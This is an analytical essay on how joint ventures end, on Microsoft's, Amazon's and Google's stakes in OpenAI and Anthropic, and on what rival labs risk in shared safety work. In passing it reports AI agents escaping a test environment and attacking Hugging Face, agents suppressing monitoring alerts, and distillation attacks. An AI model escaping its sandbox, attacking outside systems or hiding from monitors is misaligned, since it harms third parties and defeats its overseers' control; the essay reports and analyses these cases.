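According to a classic 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, summarised in *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (2023), partners can reliably transfer a business to whichever of them values it most if no owner's share is too large. An owner with a moderate share might end up either buying or selling, so it gains little by misstating what the business is worth to it. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) finds that this works even with very unequal shares if the partners accept the procedure before learning their own valuations and those valuations follow the same distribution. This is a good reason to agree exit terms at the start, but the result assumes that one partner's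 valuation reveals nothing about the other's, which is unlikely when both are judging the same unproven technology.

### Dividing patents, data and staff

If the contract does not cover dissolution, the venture's legal form determines how easily a partner can end it. Landeo and Spier note that American courts generally apply partnership law to joint ventures. Under the Uniform Partnership Act of 1914, a partner can dissolve the partnership before the agreed date but then owes damages. One member's withdrawal does not dissolve an LLC. Partners can also waive the right to ask a court for dissolution, and a Delaware court upheld such a waiver in 2008. These waivers protect the venture from a partner that threatens to force a sale, but they may trap a partner that has no other way out.

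Dissolution usually means selling the assets and dividing the cash. That works for a building, but a partner that is outbid for the venture's patents may have to stop making products that use them. To avoid this, each partner can keep its earlier technology and take a licence to the joint results. But a partner can abuse the licence by ending the venture as soon as it can exploit the results alone. Data is harder to divide, because either partner can keep a copy and the other cannot easily check.

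A venture's staff may be worth more than anything it can sell. Bernard Fulk and Laurence Long each owned half of a Delaware company that Long ran. According to Landeo and Spier, Long and his children had all the intellectual capital and threatened to leave and compete if Fulk took control. The person the court appointed to plan the sale thought outsiders would probably bid less than either owner, and recommended a shoot-out in which Long's side named the price. Buying the company's shares still would not have given Fulk its know-how.

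Leaving can also free a partner to compete. Under the revised partnership act of 1997, a partner's duty not to compete ends when it leaves, unless the contract extends that duty. A promise not to compete protects the remaining partner, but if the promise is broad, that partner can abuse it to keep the other out of a field the other worked in before the venture.

### Knowledge that nobody can return

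A contractual alliance is simpler to end than an equity joint venture. It may expire on a fixed date, or one firm may terminate it after an event such as the missed milestones in Fujitsu's agreement with Ramtron. The partners have no shares to value, so they have less to fight over, but a firm that leaves also loses less. The contract can create a hostage by licensing each firm to keep using the joint technology after a normal ending and withdrawing the licence after a breach.

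When an equity joint venture or a contractual alliance ends, each partner keeps some of what it learned. A firm can return drawings and delete files, but its engineers still know which designs failed and why. A confidentiality clause can outlast the alliance, but it is hard to enforce.

Shares also stop deterring misuse once a partner has sold them. If the partner sells its half for a fair price of 100, then uses its knowledge to take sales worth 50 from the venture, it still keeps the whole 100. The buyer could delay part of the payment for three years and reduce that part if the venture's sales fall, which would keep the seller's money at risk without anyone having to prove misuse. However, the buyer now runs the venture and could hold back sales to pay less.

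### How ventures end and change

Reuer and Ariño (2000), in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, summarise research on why many alliances are short-lived. Bruce Kogut's *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (1989) linked termination to changes in industry concentration, and his 1991 article linked it to demand shocks. Park and Russo's study of electronics ventures examined opportunism. Partners may therefore separate because their market changed, even if neither cheated.

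A joint venture can end without having failed. On the real-options view, set out in Kogut's 1991 article *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, a firm may form a venture intending to buy its partner out if the market grows. Suppose 60 of 100 ventures end within ten years, 40 through a buyout and 20 through liquidation. It would be wrong to count all 60 as failures or all 40 buyouts as successes, since some buyouts may have been planned and others may have followed a deadlock. Some of the 40 ventures that survive may also continue only because neither partner can afford to leave. Researchers would need to know whether the partners had planned the buyout and what the buyer paid.

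Partners can also change the terms and stay together. Reuer and Ariño surveyed Spanish firms about their alliances, 45% of which involved equity, and found that one fifth had renegotiated the original contract. Renegotiation was more likely when the structure did not suit the alliance's hazards, when the firm had made specialised investments, and when a change in its strategy affected the alliance. It was less likely when the contract had more safeguards. Changes in the business environment had no significant effect.

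The first result suggests that some firms correct a poor choice of structure. When Reuer and Ariño separated alliances with too much governance from those with too little, the link with renegotiation was significant only for those that seemed to have more than they needed. But the two links did not differ significantly from each other, and the analysis covered only 71 alliances, of which about 14 had renegotiated.

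The survey recorded whether the firms renegotiated but not who gained, so the result for specialised investments could be good or bad for the firm that made them. A firm with a lot at stake has more reason to pay for improving the contract, but its partner also has more opportunity to demand better terms.

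## What do Big Tech's minority stakes in AI labs protect?

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have revised the terms of their alliance at least twice since October 2025. OpenAI is a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. Microsoft owns part of it, sells it computing power and competes with it. Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each investor holds a minority stake alongside long-term contracts, so the deals can help test what equity adds.

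### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* recounts that Microsoft became the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and that OpenAI could run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI later needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide. After almost a year of difficult negotiations, the two restructured the deal in October 2025. The new deal left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit corporation, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's share has shrunk since then. Microsoft has also had no board observer since July 2024, when it gave up a non-voting seat it had held for some months.

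Under the original deal, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's own board would decide when that had happened, so OpenAI could end those rights by making a judgement that a court could hardly check. The October agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such claim.

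In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, although its products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a cap. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity he describes was already part of the April agreement.

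### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as summarised in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Those amounts are only about 11% and 10% of Fortune's $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic, probably because that valuation includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

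Neither investor can vote its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no vote but generally becomes voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. A company organised by Anthropic's seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Amazon could buy much more Class N stock without gaining any say over Anthropic's policy.

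Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, presumably by a count that includes unissued shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon can waive this limit and Google can waive its own 14.99% limit.

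| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025, less since | 14.6%, plus convertible notes | 13.4% |
| Votes and board | No board observer since July 2024 | No votes, board seat or observer | No votes |
| Money invested | Over $13 billion | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the public offering |
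| Lab's purchase commitment | $250 billion of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
| Access to the lab's models | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Sells Claude through its cloud | Sells Claude through its cloud |
| Exclusivity | None since April 2026, but Azure gets products first | None | None |

### Which terms guard against which risks?

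An investor that builds data centres for a lab risks having nobody to use them. Amazon's Rainier campus, for example, is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. To protect such investments, Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum amount with Amazon. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

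This resembles the cancellation payment in Williamson's hostage model, but it is harsher. In the earlier example, the buyer owed $15 if it cancelled the order and $35 if it completed it. If the buyer owed $35 either way, it would take the product whenever it had any value, even if that value was less than the $20 still needed to make it. This waste is probably modest for a data centre, because the owner pays for the building and chips before anyone uses them.

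Amazon's chips also seem less tied to Anthropic than the word "dedicated" suggests. OpenAI plans to use two gigawatts of the same type, Trainium, and Anthropic says demand for its services exceeds the computing power it can get. If Anthropic left, Amazon could probably find another customer for the chips. A general fall in demand for AI would hurt Amazon much more.

Microsoft's product plans also depend on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped supplying models, Microsoft would have to replace them in its own software, but its licence protects it from that until 2032. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft is also reducing this risk by developing its own frontier models. It still depends heavily on OpenAI as a customer. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from their agreements, almost 11% of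 its revenue, and OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion when the quarter ended.

For a lab, the danger is partly hold-up. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Its main protection is technical, since it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes. This lets it move some of its work if one supplier demands more money. But the minimum commitments that protect Amazon from hold-up increase Anthropic's exposure to it, because they limit how much Anthropic can save by leaving.

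The other danger is that a lab's confidential information leaks to its partner. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help them build competing products. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic serves, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. OpenAI may be more exposed, because it licenses its technology to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever came first.

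| Risk | Who bears it | Main safeguard | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab uses less computing power than planned | Investor | Minimum spending | The lab may be unable to pay |
| The lab stops supplying its models | Investor | Licence or resale agreement | Competitors can get the same models |
| The lab succeeds through other clouds | Investor | Shares, and Microsoft's revenue share | The revenue share is capped |
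| The investor demands better terms or favours other customers | Lab | Several suppliers and types of chip | Moving is slow and expensive |
| The investor uses what it learns to compete | Lab | Limits on votes and board access | Selling the lab's products reveals information anyway |

Anthropic also tries to stop knowledge from leaving with its staff. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a class of employee stock that holders lose if they join a competitor. This looks like a weak hostage. The stock carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits, so an engineer with a good offer elsewhere would give up almost nothing by leaving.

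### Does the equity do the safeguarding?

The shares give the investors some reason to treat the labs well. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so it loses by cheating only if the damage to Anthropic is more than about seven times what Amazon gains. For Google the figure is about 7.5. Suppose Amazon made $10 billion by using Anthropic's commercial information to increase Nova's sales, and this reduced Anthropic's value by $30 billion. Amazon would lose $4.4 billion on its shares, or about $7 billion if it had converted all its notes, and would still profit.

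This is a stronger deterrent than the 8% stake in a typical biotechnology partnership, but it is hardly enough by itself between competitors. The public offering may have weakened this deterrent. The Japanese carmakers' stakes were hard to sell, whereas Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq. Amazon could avoid the loss by selling its shares before the damage became visible, although it would be difficult to sell such a large holding quickly or quietly.

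Equity protects an investor even less from a general fall in demand. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. If sales fell far short of expectations, Anthropic might be unable to make its minimum payments. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value at the same time, so the stake adds to Amazon's risk.

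The shares are useful when a lab does very well with another company's help. If OpenAI sells more through Amazon's cloud, Microsoft loses some cloud business, but its holding in OpenAI gains value. Microsoft also collects a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20% according to Ámbito, though that figure is unconfirmed. At that rate, $1 billion of sales through Amazon would bring Microsoft $200 million, as long as total payments stayed under the cap. The shares offer longer protection because they have no cap or end date.

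Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI also suggests that contracts provide most of the detailed protection. Microsoft owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI and still gave up its exclusive licence. Its stake may have helped it get other things in return, such as payments that no longer depend on AGI, but it had to negotiate for them. Suppliers evidently do not need a large stake to get a minimum payment either. Anthropic has promised to spend $44.9 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although Microsoft is a much smaller shareholder in Anthropic than Amazon or Google.

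### Would finance explain the stakes better?

Anthropic's need for money explains its early deals well. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Anthropic turned to Amazon and Google for computing power, that the two agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion, and that Anthropic spent much of the money on their cloud services. In effect, each investor helped a customer buy its product. A young company with little revenue could not have signed such contracts on its own credit, and the investors received shares for taking the risk.

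Suppliers also finance Anthropic with debt. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Each $1 billion of notes issued in such a period would therefore cost Anthropic another $40 million a year. Such a penalty can discourage misconduct without votes or a joint board, if the parties can agree on what counts as a breach.

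The later investments look more like staged options. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to milestones for computing capacity. Google tied part of its funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic has blacked out the targets in the public exhibits. Each investor can commit more as the technology succeeds, as real-options theory would predict. The convertible notes also fit the theory, because the holder is a lender if the company does badly and can become a shareholder if it does well. In April 2026, notes made up $42.2 billion of Amazon's $74.2 billion holding, according to Fortune (2026).

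Anthropic could raise money from investors other than its suppliers. The investment fund GIC lists many financial investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, alongside $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. When Anthropic went public, it raised $81.3 billion, but it also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the price the public paid, to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms, most of them its suppliers. Perhaps Anthropic wanted these suppliers to have a stake in its success. It may equally have wanted guaranteed buyers for a very large sale, especially since it has committed $895.4 billion to chips and computing power through 2045.

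Market access is valuable, but it explains the resale agreements better than it explains the stakes. In 2023, Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue by selling through the cloud companies' marketplaces, and from January to September 2026 that share was about 44%. However, a cloud company that keeps a fee on each sale has a reason to sell Claude even without a stake, and an outside investor could have supplied the money.

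The investors may have structured their stakes this way to avoid merger review. US premerger notification rules generally cover voting shares, so a company can build up a large non-voting stake without a filing. The UK's competition authority may examine shareholdings of 15% or more for influence, and Google's limit is 14.99%. Both investors can waive their limits, which suggests that the limits protect them more than Anthropic. None of this proves the motive, since non-voting shares also suit founders who want to keep control, and Lichtenberg points out that Microsoft took a similar stake when it rescued Apple in 1997.

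### Influence without control

Competition authorities have examined whether such investors can influence a lab without owning most of it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers the three partnerships described here and draws on documents the FTC ordered the companies to provide. It found that the investors had received, to differing degrees, consultation rights, some control or exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

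FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the labs to change suppliers. They did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law. Their study predates the 2026 changes, so its findings on exclusivity no longer apply to Microsoft and OpenAI.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether each deal counted as a merger. A deal can count if one firm gains "material influence" over another's policy, which requires much less than a majority of the votes. The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic. It had cleared Amazon's deal two months earlier because Anthropic's British business was too small for a review, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had gained influence.

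Microsoft's case was closer. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. It therefore found no new merger to review, but it did not find that the partnership was harmless. One consideration was that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, which supports the view that supply contracts can give an investor power that its shares do not.

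The political debate over these stakes is unresolved. Anthropic warns investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. In November 2026 Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### What does an investor in two rival labs want?

Amazon now owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, bought shares in Anthropic's private placement. Amazon and Microsoft also supply both labs, so they can learn how fast each is expanding. Where they resell a lab's models, they can also learn something about what its customers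 buy.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Suppose Amazon has spare capacity that would add $10 billion to Anthropic's value or $25 billion to OpenAI's. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would gain $1.46 billion in the first case, and its stake in OpenAI would gain $1.25 billion in the second. If we ignore what each lab would pay, Amazon would gain more by giving the capacity to Anthropic, even though the capacity would add much more value to OpenAI.

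A common investor might also encourage rivals to cooperate, since it gains when either of them does. But Amazon's stakes are unequal, so a joint project that cost Anthropic $1 billion would have to be worth more than $2.9 billion to OpenAI before Amazon gained on its shares. An investor with equal stakes would support any project that benefited the two labs overall. It might also support things the public would not want, such as higher prices or slower competition, which is one reason competition authorities worry about common ownership.

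Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer at Anthropic, so it has little formal power to press either view. These terms fit the pattern Devarakonda and Reuer found in biotechnology partnerships, where investors allied with a firm's competitors less often had a board seat. The terms also limit what Amazon learns, so it would be a poor monitor of a joint project between the labs, although it could make its funding or computing power conditional on their taking part.

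These deals are also an imperfect guide to how rival labs should work together on safety. A cloud company mainly supplies computing power, and the parties can measure the capacity delivered and the dollars spent, so there would be a clear record if a lab broke a minimum-spending promise. In joint safety research, each lab would contribute researchers and knowledge, and a contract cannot set a similar minimum for insight. Amazon also has a reason to help Anthropic apart from its shares, because it earns revenue when Anthropic grows. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compete for the same customers and have no comparable business with each other to lose.

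## What would rival AI labs put at risk in a shared safety effort?

OpenAI said at a Washington briefing in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with its main competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 (The Information, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

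How much a lab would risk depends on what the partners do together. They could exchange reports of incidents and threats, test each other's models, do joint research on unreleased models, or run a shared research facility.

### What each task would expose

Labs that exchange reports tell each other how their safeguards failed or how someone attacked their models. One such attack is distillation, or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists information that could help labs detect it, such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two labs can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Such reports reveal a lab's weaknesses but little about how to build a better model. The labs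 need a common format and a fast channel for emergencies, but can otherwise work separately.

A lab can't tell how many incidents its partner has left out of its reports, and the partner may not know about them either. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If OpenAI had reported nothing to a partner that week, it would have looked dishonest even if it didn't yet know about the attack.

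When labs test each other's models, the tester needs access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The tester could save the model's answers to train its own model, or publicise the weaknesses it finds. The model's owner learns the tester's methods and could train the model to pass those tests. The owner can count the tester's queries, but if a test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tester may have been careless. The labs work in rounds in which one tests, the other makes changes, and the first tests again. Many tests also work on other models, so neither lab loses much if the arrangement ends.

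Joint research on unreleased models exposes much more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI will give outside safety assessors when they need it, including checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its engineers. Researchers from a rival lab would probably need much of the same, and their employer sells a competing model. They would also have to work closely with the owner's engineers, because a new monitoring method may require changes to the model, which may then require changes to the monitoring.

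Shared safety work also exposes labs to hold-up. If a lab builds tools that suit only its partner's model, the partner could demand concessions by threatening to withdraw access.

A shared research facility would have its own staff and computers. Members could see how much money and computing power each contributed, but not whether each had sent its best researchers. If the facility closed, its chips would be easy to reuse while demand for computing power is high, but the research team and its custom software might be worth little.

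If the facility's staff studied only older models or ones they trained themselves, their work could reveal less than joint research on a member's unreleased model would, but their findings might not apply to the newest systems. Staff from several labs would also work side by side for years, learning each other's skills and perhaps recruiting each other.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on these descriptions.

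| | Incident and threat reports | Testing each other's models | Joint research on unreleased models | Common research facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab discloses | Failed safeguards and signs of attack | Access to a model; testing methods | Checkpoints, code, training data and plans | Whatever it brings, plus its staff's skills |
| What a rival could gain | Knowledge of weaknesses | Outputs to train on; answers to tests | Training methods and an early look at products | Skills, recruits and joint results |
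| Appropriation hazard | Low | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | High | Medium to high, depending on what members bring |
| How observable effort is | Reports are visible, omissions are not | Queries are visible, care is not | Poorly | Money and chips are visible, quality of staff is not |
| Asset specificity | Low | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low for chips, high for the team and its software |
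| Continuous coordination | Low, except in emergencies | Medium | High | High |

### Why are labs unusual partners?

Frontier labs keep many of their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, and their competitors have the expertise to use any they learn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build similar products, so an engineer from one could quickly see the value of a technique at another. Some partners in the telecommunications alliances Sampson studied may have known too little about each other's fields to use what they learned.

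Frontier labs seem to have a lot to take from each other even when they have the same expertise, because training a model is so expensive that even a small improvement in method can be worth a great deal. Sampson's reasoning also implies that firms with the same expertise have little to take from each other, which seems wrong for these labs.

Safety methods can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT useful. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, will analyse models during training for both debugging and alignment (making models behave as intended). A tool that shows why a model deceives its users might also show why it fails at mathematics. A lab could therefore join a safety project in good faith and still gain a commercial advantage from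 it.

Safety research also benefits labs that did not pay for it. Suppose a new method would cost $60 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five labs. If all five shared the cost equally, each would pay $12 million and gain a net $8 million. But a lab that stayed out could gain the full $20 million once the others published the method. If only two labs split the cost, each would lose a net $10 million.

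Labs outside the group can also undo its work. Just Security describes a plan in which American labs would first release powerful models only to trusted partners, to delay distillation by Chinese labs. The plan could fail if even one lab released a comparable model widely.

### What have labs already lost?

The clearest evidence that AI labs are vulnerable to copying by rivals comes from distillation. A competitor sends a model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without seeing the original's code. Just Security reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information in 2026 about Chinese labs doing this on an industrial scale, using deception to get access.

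Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies. He testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a different gap, the one in cyber capabilities between models that developers keep to themselves and models that anyone can download. It found that this gap shrank less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

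Neither comparison isolates the effect of distillation, since labs that lag behind also improve through their own research. Meserole also represents companies that want help against distillation. But the figures suggest how much an early look could help a partner. If a lab's lead is 4 to 6 months, two months of early access to an unreleased model would equal a third to half of that lead.

A lab does not need an alliance to distil a rival's public model, because it can try to open an account like any other customer. Letting a partner test the model therefore adds little risk, unless the partner gets far more queries than a customer would or a version without safeguards. The reported cases of distillation show that a model's outputs are worth copying, but they involve outsiders, so they are weak evidence of whether a partner would do the same.

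Labs have also accused each other of taking secrets through the people they hire. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026, partly because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claims again (Chen, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, 2026).

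OpenAI may have taken nothing, but the case illustrates that a lab has to prove what its rival did, not just that an engineer moved. That could be even harder to prove in a joint project, because the partner's engineers would have had permission to see the material. But engineers already move between labs, so some of this knowledge would leak even without an alliance.

The labs' existing agreements seem to involve fairly modest disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum has organised several information-sharing efforts among its members. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and to let outsiders assess their safety practices. The commitments it lists do not include opening unreleased models to rivals.

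Even on distillation, which threatens all Forum members, Meserole said they had been cautious about discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it. He attributes this to antitrust law. The writers at Just Security, who helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, do too, but they accept that competition and personal rivalries may also matter. The limited sharing so far is therefore weak evidence that labs fear losing knowledge to each other.

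### Could shared safety information become evidence in court?

A lab's safety information can also hurt it even when every partner is honest, because courts and regulators can demand documents. The deterrence condition does not cover this risk because it deals only with cheating.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words. For example, it cites Anthropic's warning to investors, filed two days before the lawsuit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

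California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI itself reported these cases, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as an OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A joint safety project would probably produce findings of this kind.

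Most of this evidence was public or came from what OpenAI told the state, and none of the reported examples is a confidential report from one lab to another. But a confidentiality clause may not keep such reports out of court. OpenAI's response to California's subpoenas included redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about security incidents, according to the complaint as excerpted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

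Stanford law professor Daniel Ho expects that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other, could produce a fuller account of the attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Another 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

A lab that receives a report takes a risk too. The California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. If another lab had warned OpenAI about a similar escape a month earlier, the state could have used that warning to support its case. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that a lab not ask about failures at other labs.

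The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two OpenAI organisations committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost far more.

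Staying silent is also risky. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and of stonewalling state investigations. A lab that warned others promptly could later use those warnings to show that it had taken care. Fear of litigation probably discourages labs from analyzing their own mistakes frankly in writing more than from sending brief technical alerts, such as a warning about an attacker's network address.

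Cooperation can also lead to a lawsuit. The Center for AI Safety reports that a separate antitrust suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

### Is there much for a rival to take?

Labs already publish a good deal about safety, and a partner gains nothing by taking knowledge that anyone can read. OpenAI published both its own technical report on the Hugging Face attack and an independent one. Goodfire plans to publish what it discovers at OpenAI, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Google DeepMind has published a paper on the severe harms that advanced AI could cause, which the nonprofits' complaint cites.

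Labs choose what to publish and have a reason to leave out details that would help a competitor. Published research is therefore a poor guide to the risks of joint work on unreleased models. It is better evidence that labs can safely exchange incident reports and general testing methods.

Labs can also gain when their rivals are safer. The nonprofits sued five developers, although their complaint opens with the attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's spokesperson says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. This claim is partly a legal defence, but if it is true, a solution found by one lab could help them all. The benefit is uncertain because California sued only OpenAI, and competitors may win customers from a lab in trouble.

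Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the labs' cooperation to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison works best for incident reports, because an airline can learn from a rival's near miss without learning how to win its passengers. A lab that studies a rival's unreleased model, however, may learn how to build a better one.

Suppose a lab has a method for detecting escaped agents, and keeping it secret would earn the lab an extra $10 million. Sharing it would reduce the chance of a serious accident at a rival from 10% to 5%. If such an accident would cost the lab $300 million through new restrictions and lost public confidence, sharing would save it $15 million on average, so the lab should share the method even if it gets nothing in return.

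If the same method also made agents more capable, so that keeping it secret was worth $40 million, the lab would do better not to share it. When the work begins, the partners may not know whether the results will be worth keeping secret. They could set out to study how a model deceives its testers, expecting to give the results away, and discover a better way to train it.

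## Can technical limits on access do the work of equity?

A lab that cannot predict what a joint project will reveal can still limit what its partner is able to see. Such limits reduce what the partner could gain by cheating (*G* in the deterrence condition), whereas equity increases what it stands to lose (*sL*).

Suppose a partner with no shares in a project could gain 30 by taking knowledge from it. Deterring the partner would require a hostage worth 30. If the owner shows the partner only a tenth of that knowledge by value, the gain falls to 3, and a contract with a modest penalty may be enough. The main drawback is that the partners can no longer do some of the research. If the limits reduce the project's value by 30, the partners would do better with a joint venture that protects the knowledge equally well and costs an extra 20 to run.

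Limits on access also help protect against carelessness and theft, because they reduce the number of files a partner holds and could lose. Even a partner with a large shareholding can lose files to hackers.

### Five levels of access

An application programming interface (API) lets a tester's software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The model stays on the owner's computers, and the tester never sees its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The tester can run thousands of conversations to look for deception or a willingness to help criminals, but can learn little about why the model behaves as it does. Providing API access costs the owner very little because labs already sell it to customers. The tester gives up some secrecy, since the owner can log its prompts.

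Labs also place filters around a model to block dangerous requests. If the owner relaxes them for a tester's account, the tester can see how the model responds without them. The tester still cannot access the weights, but the answers may include instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack, so the owner has to vet testers and trust them to store the answers securely.

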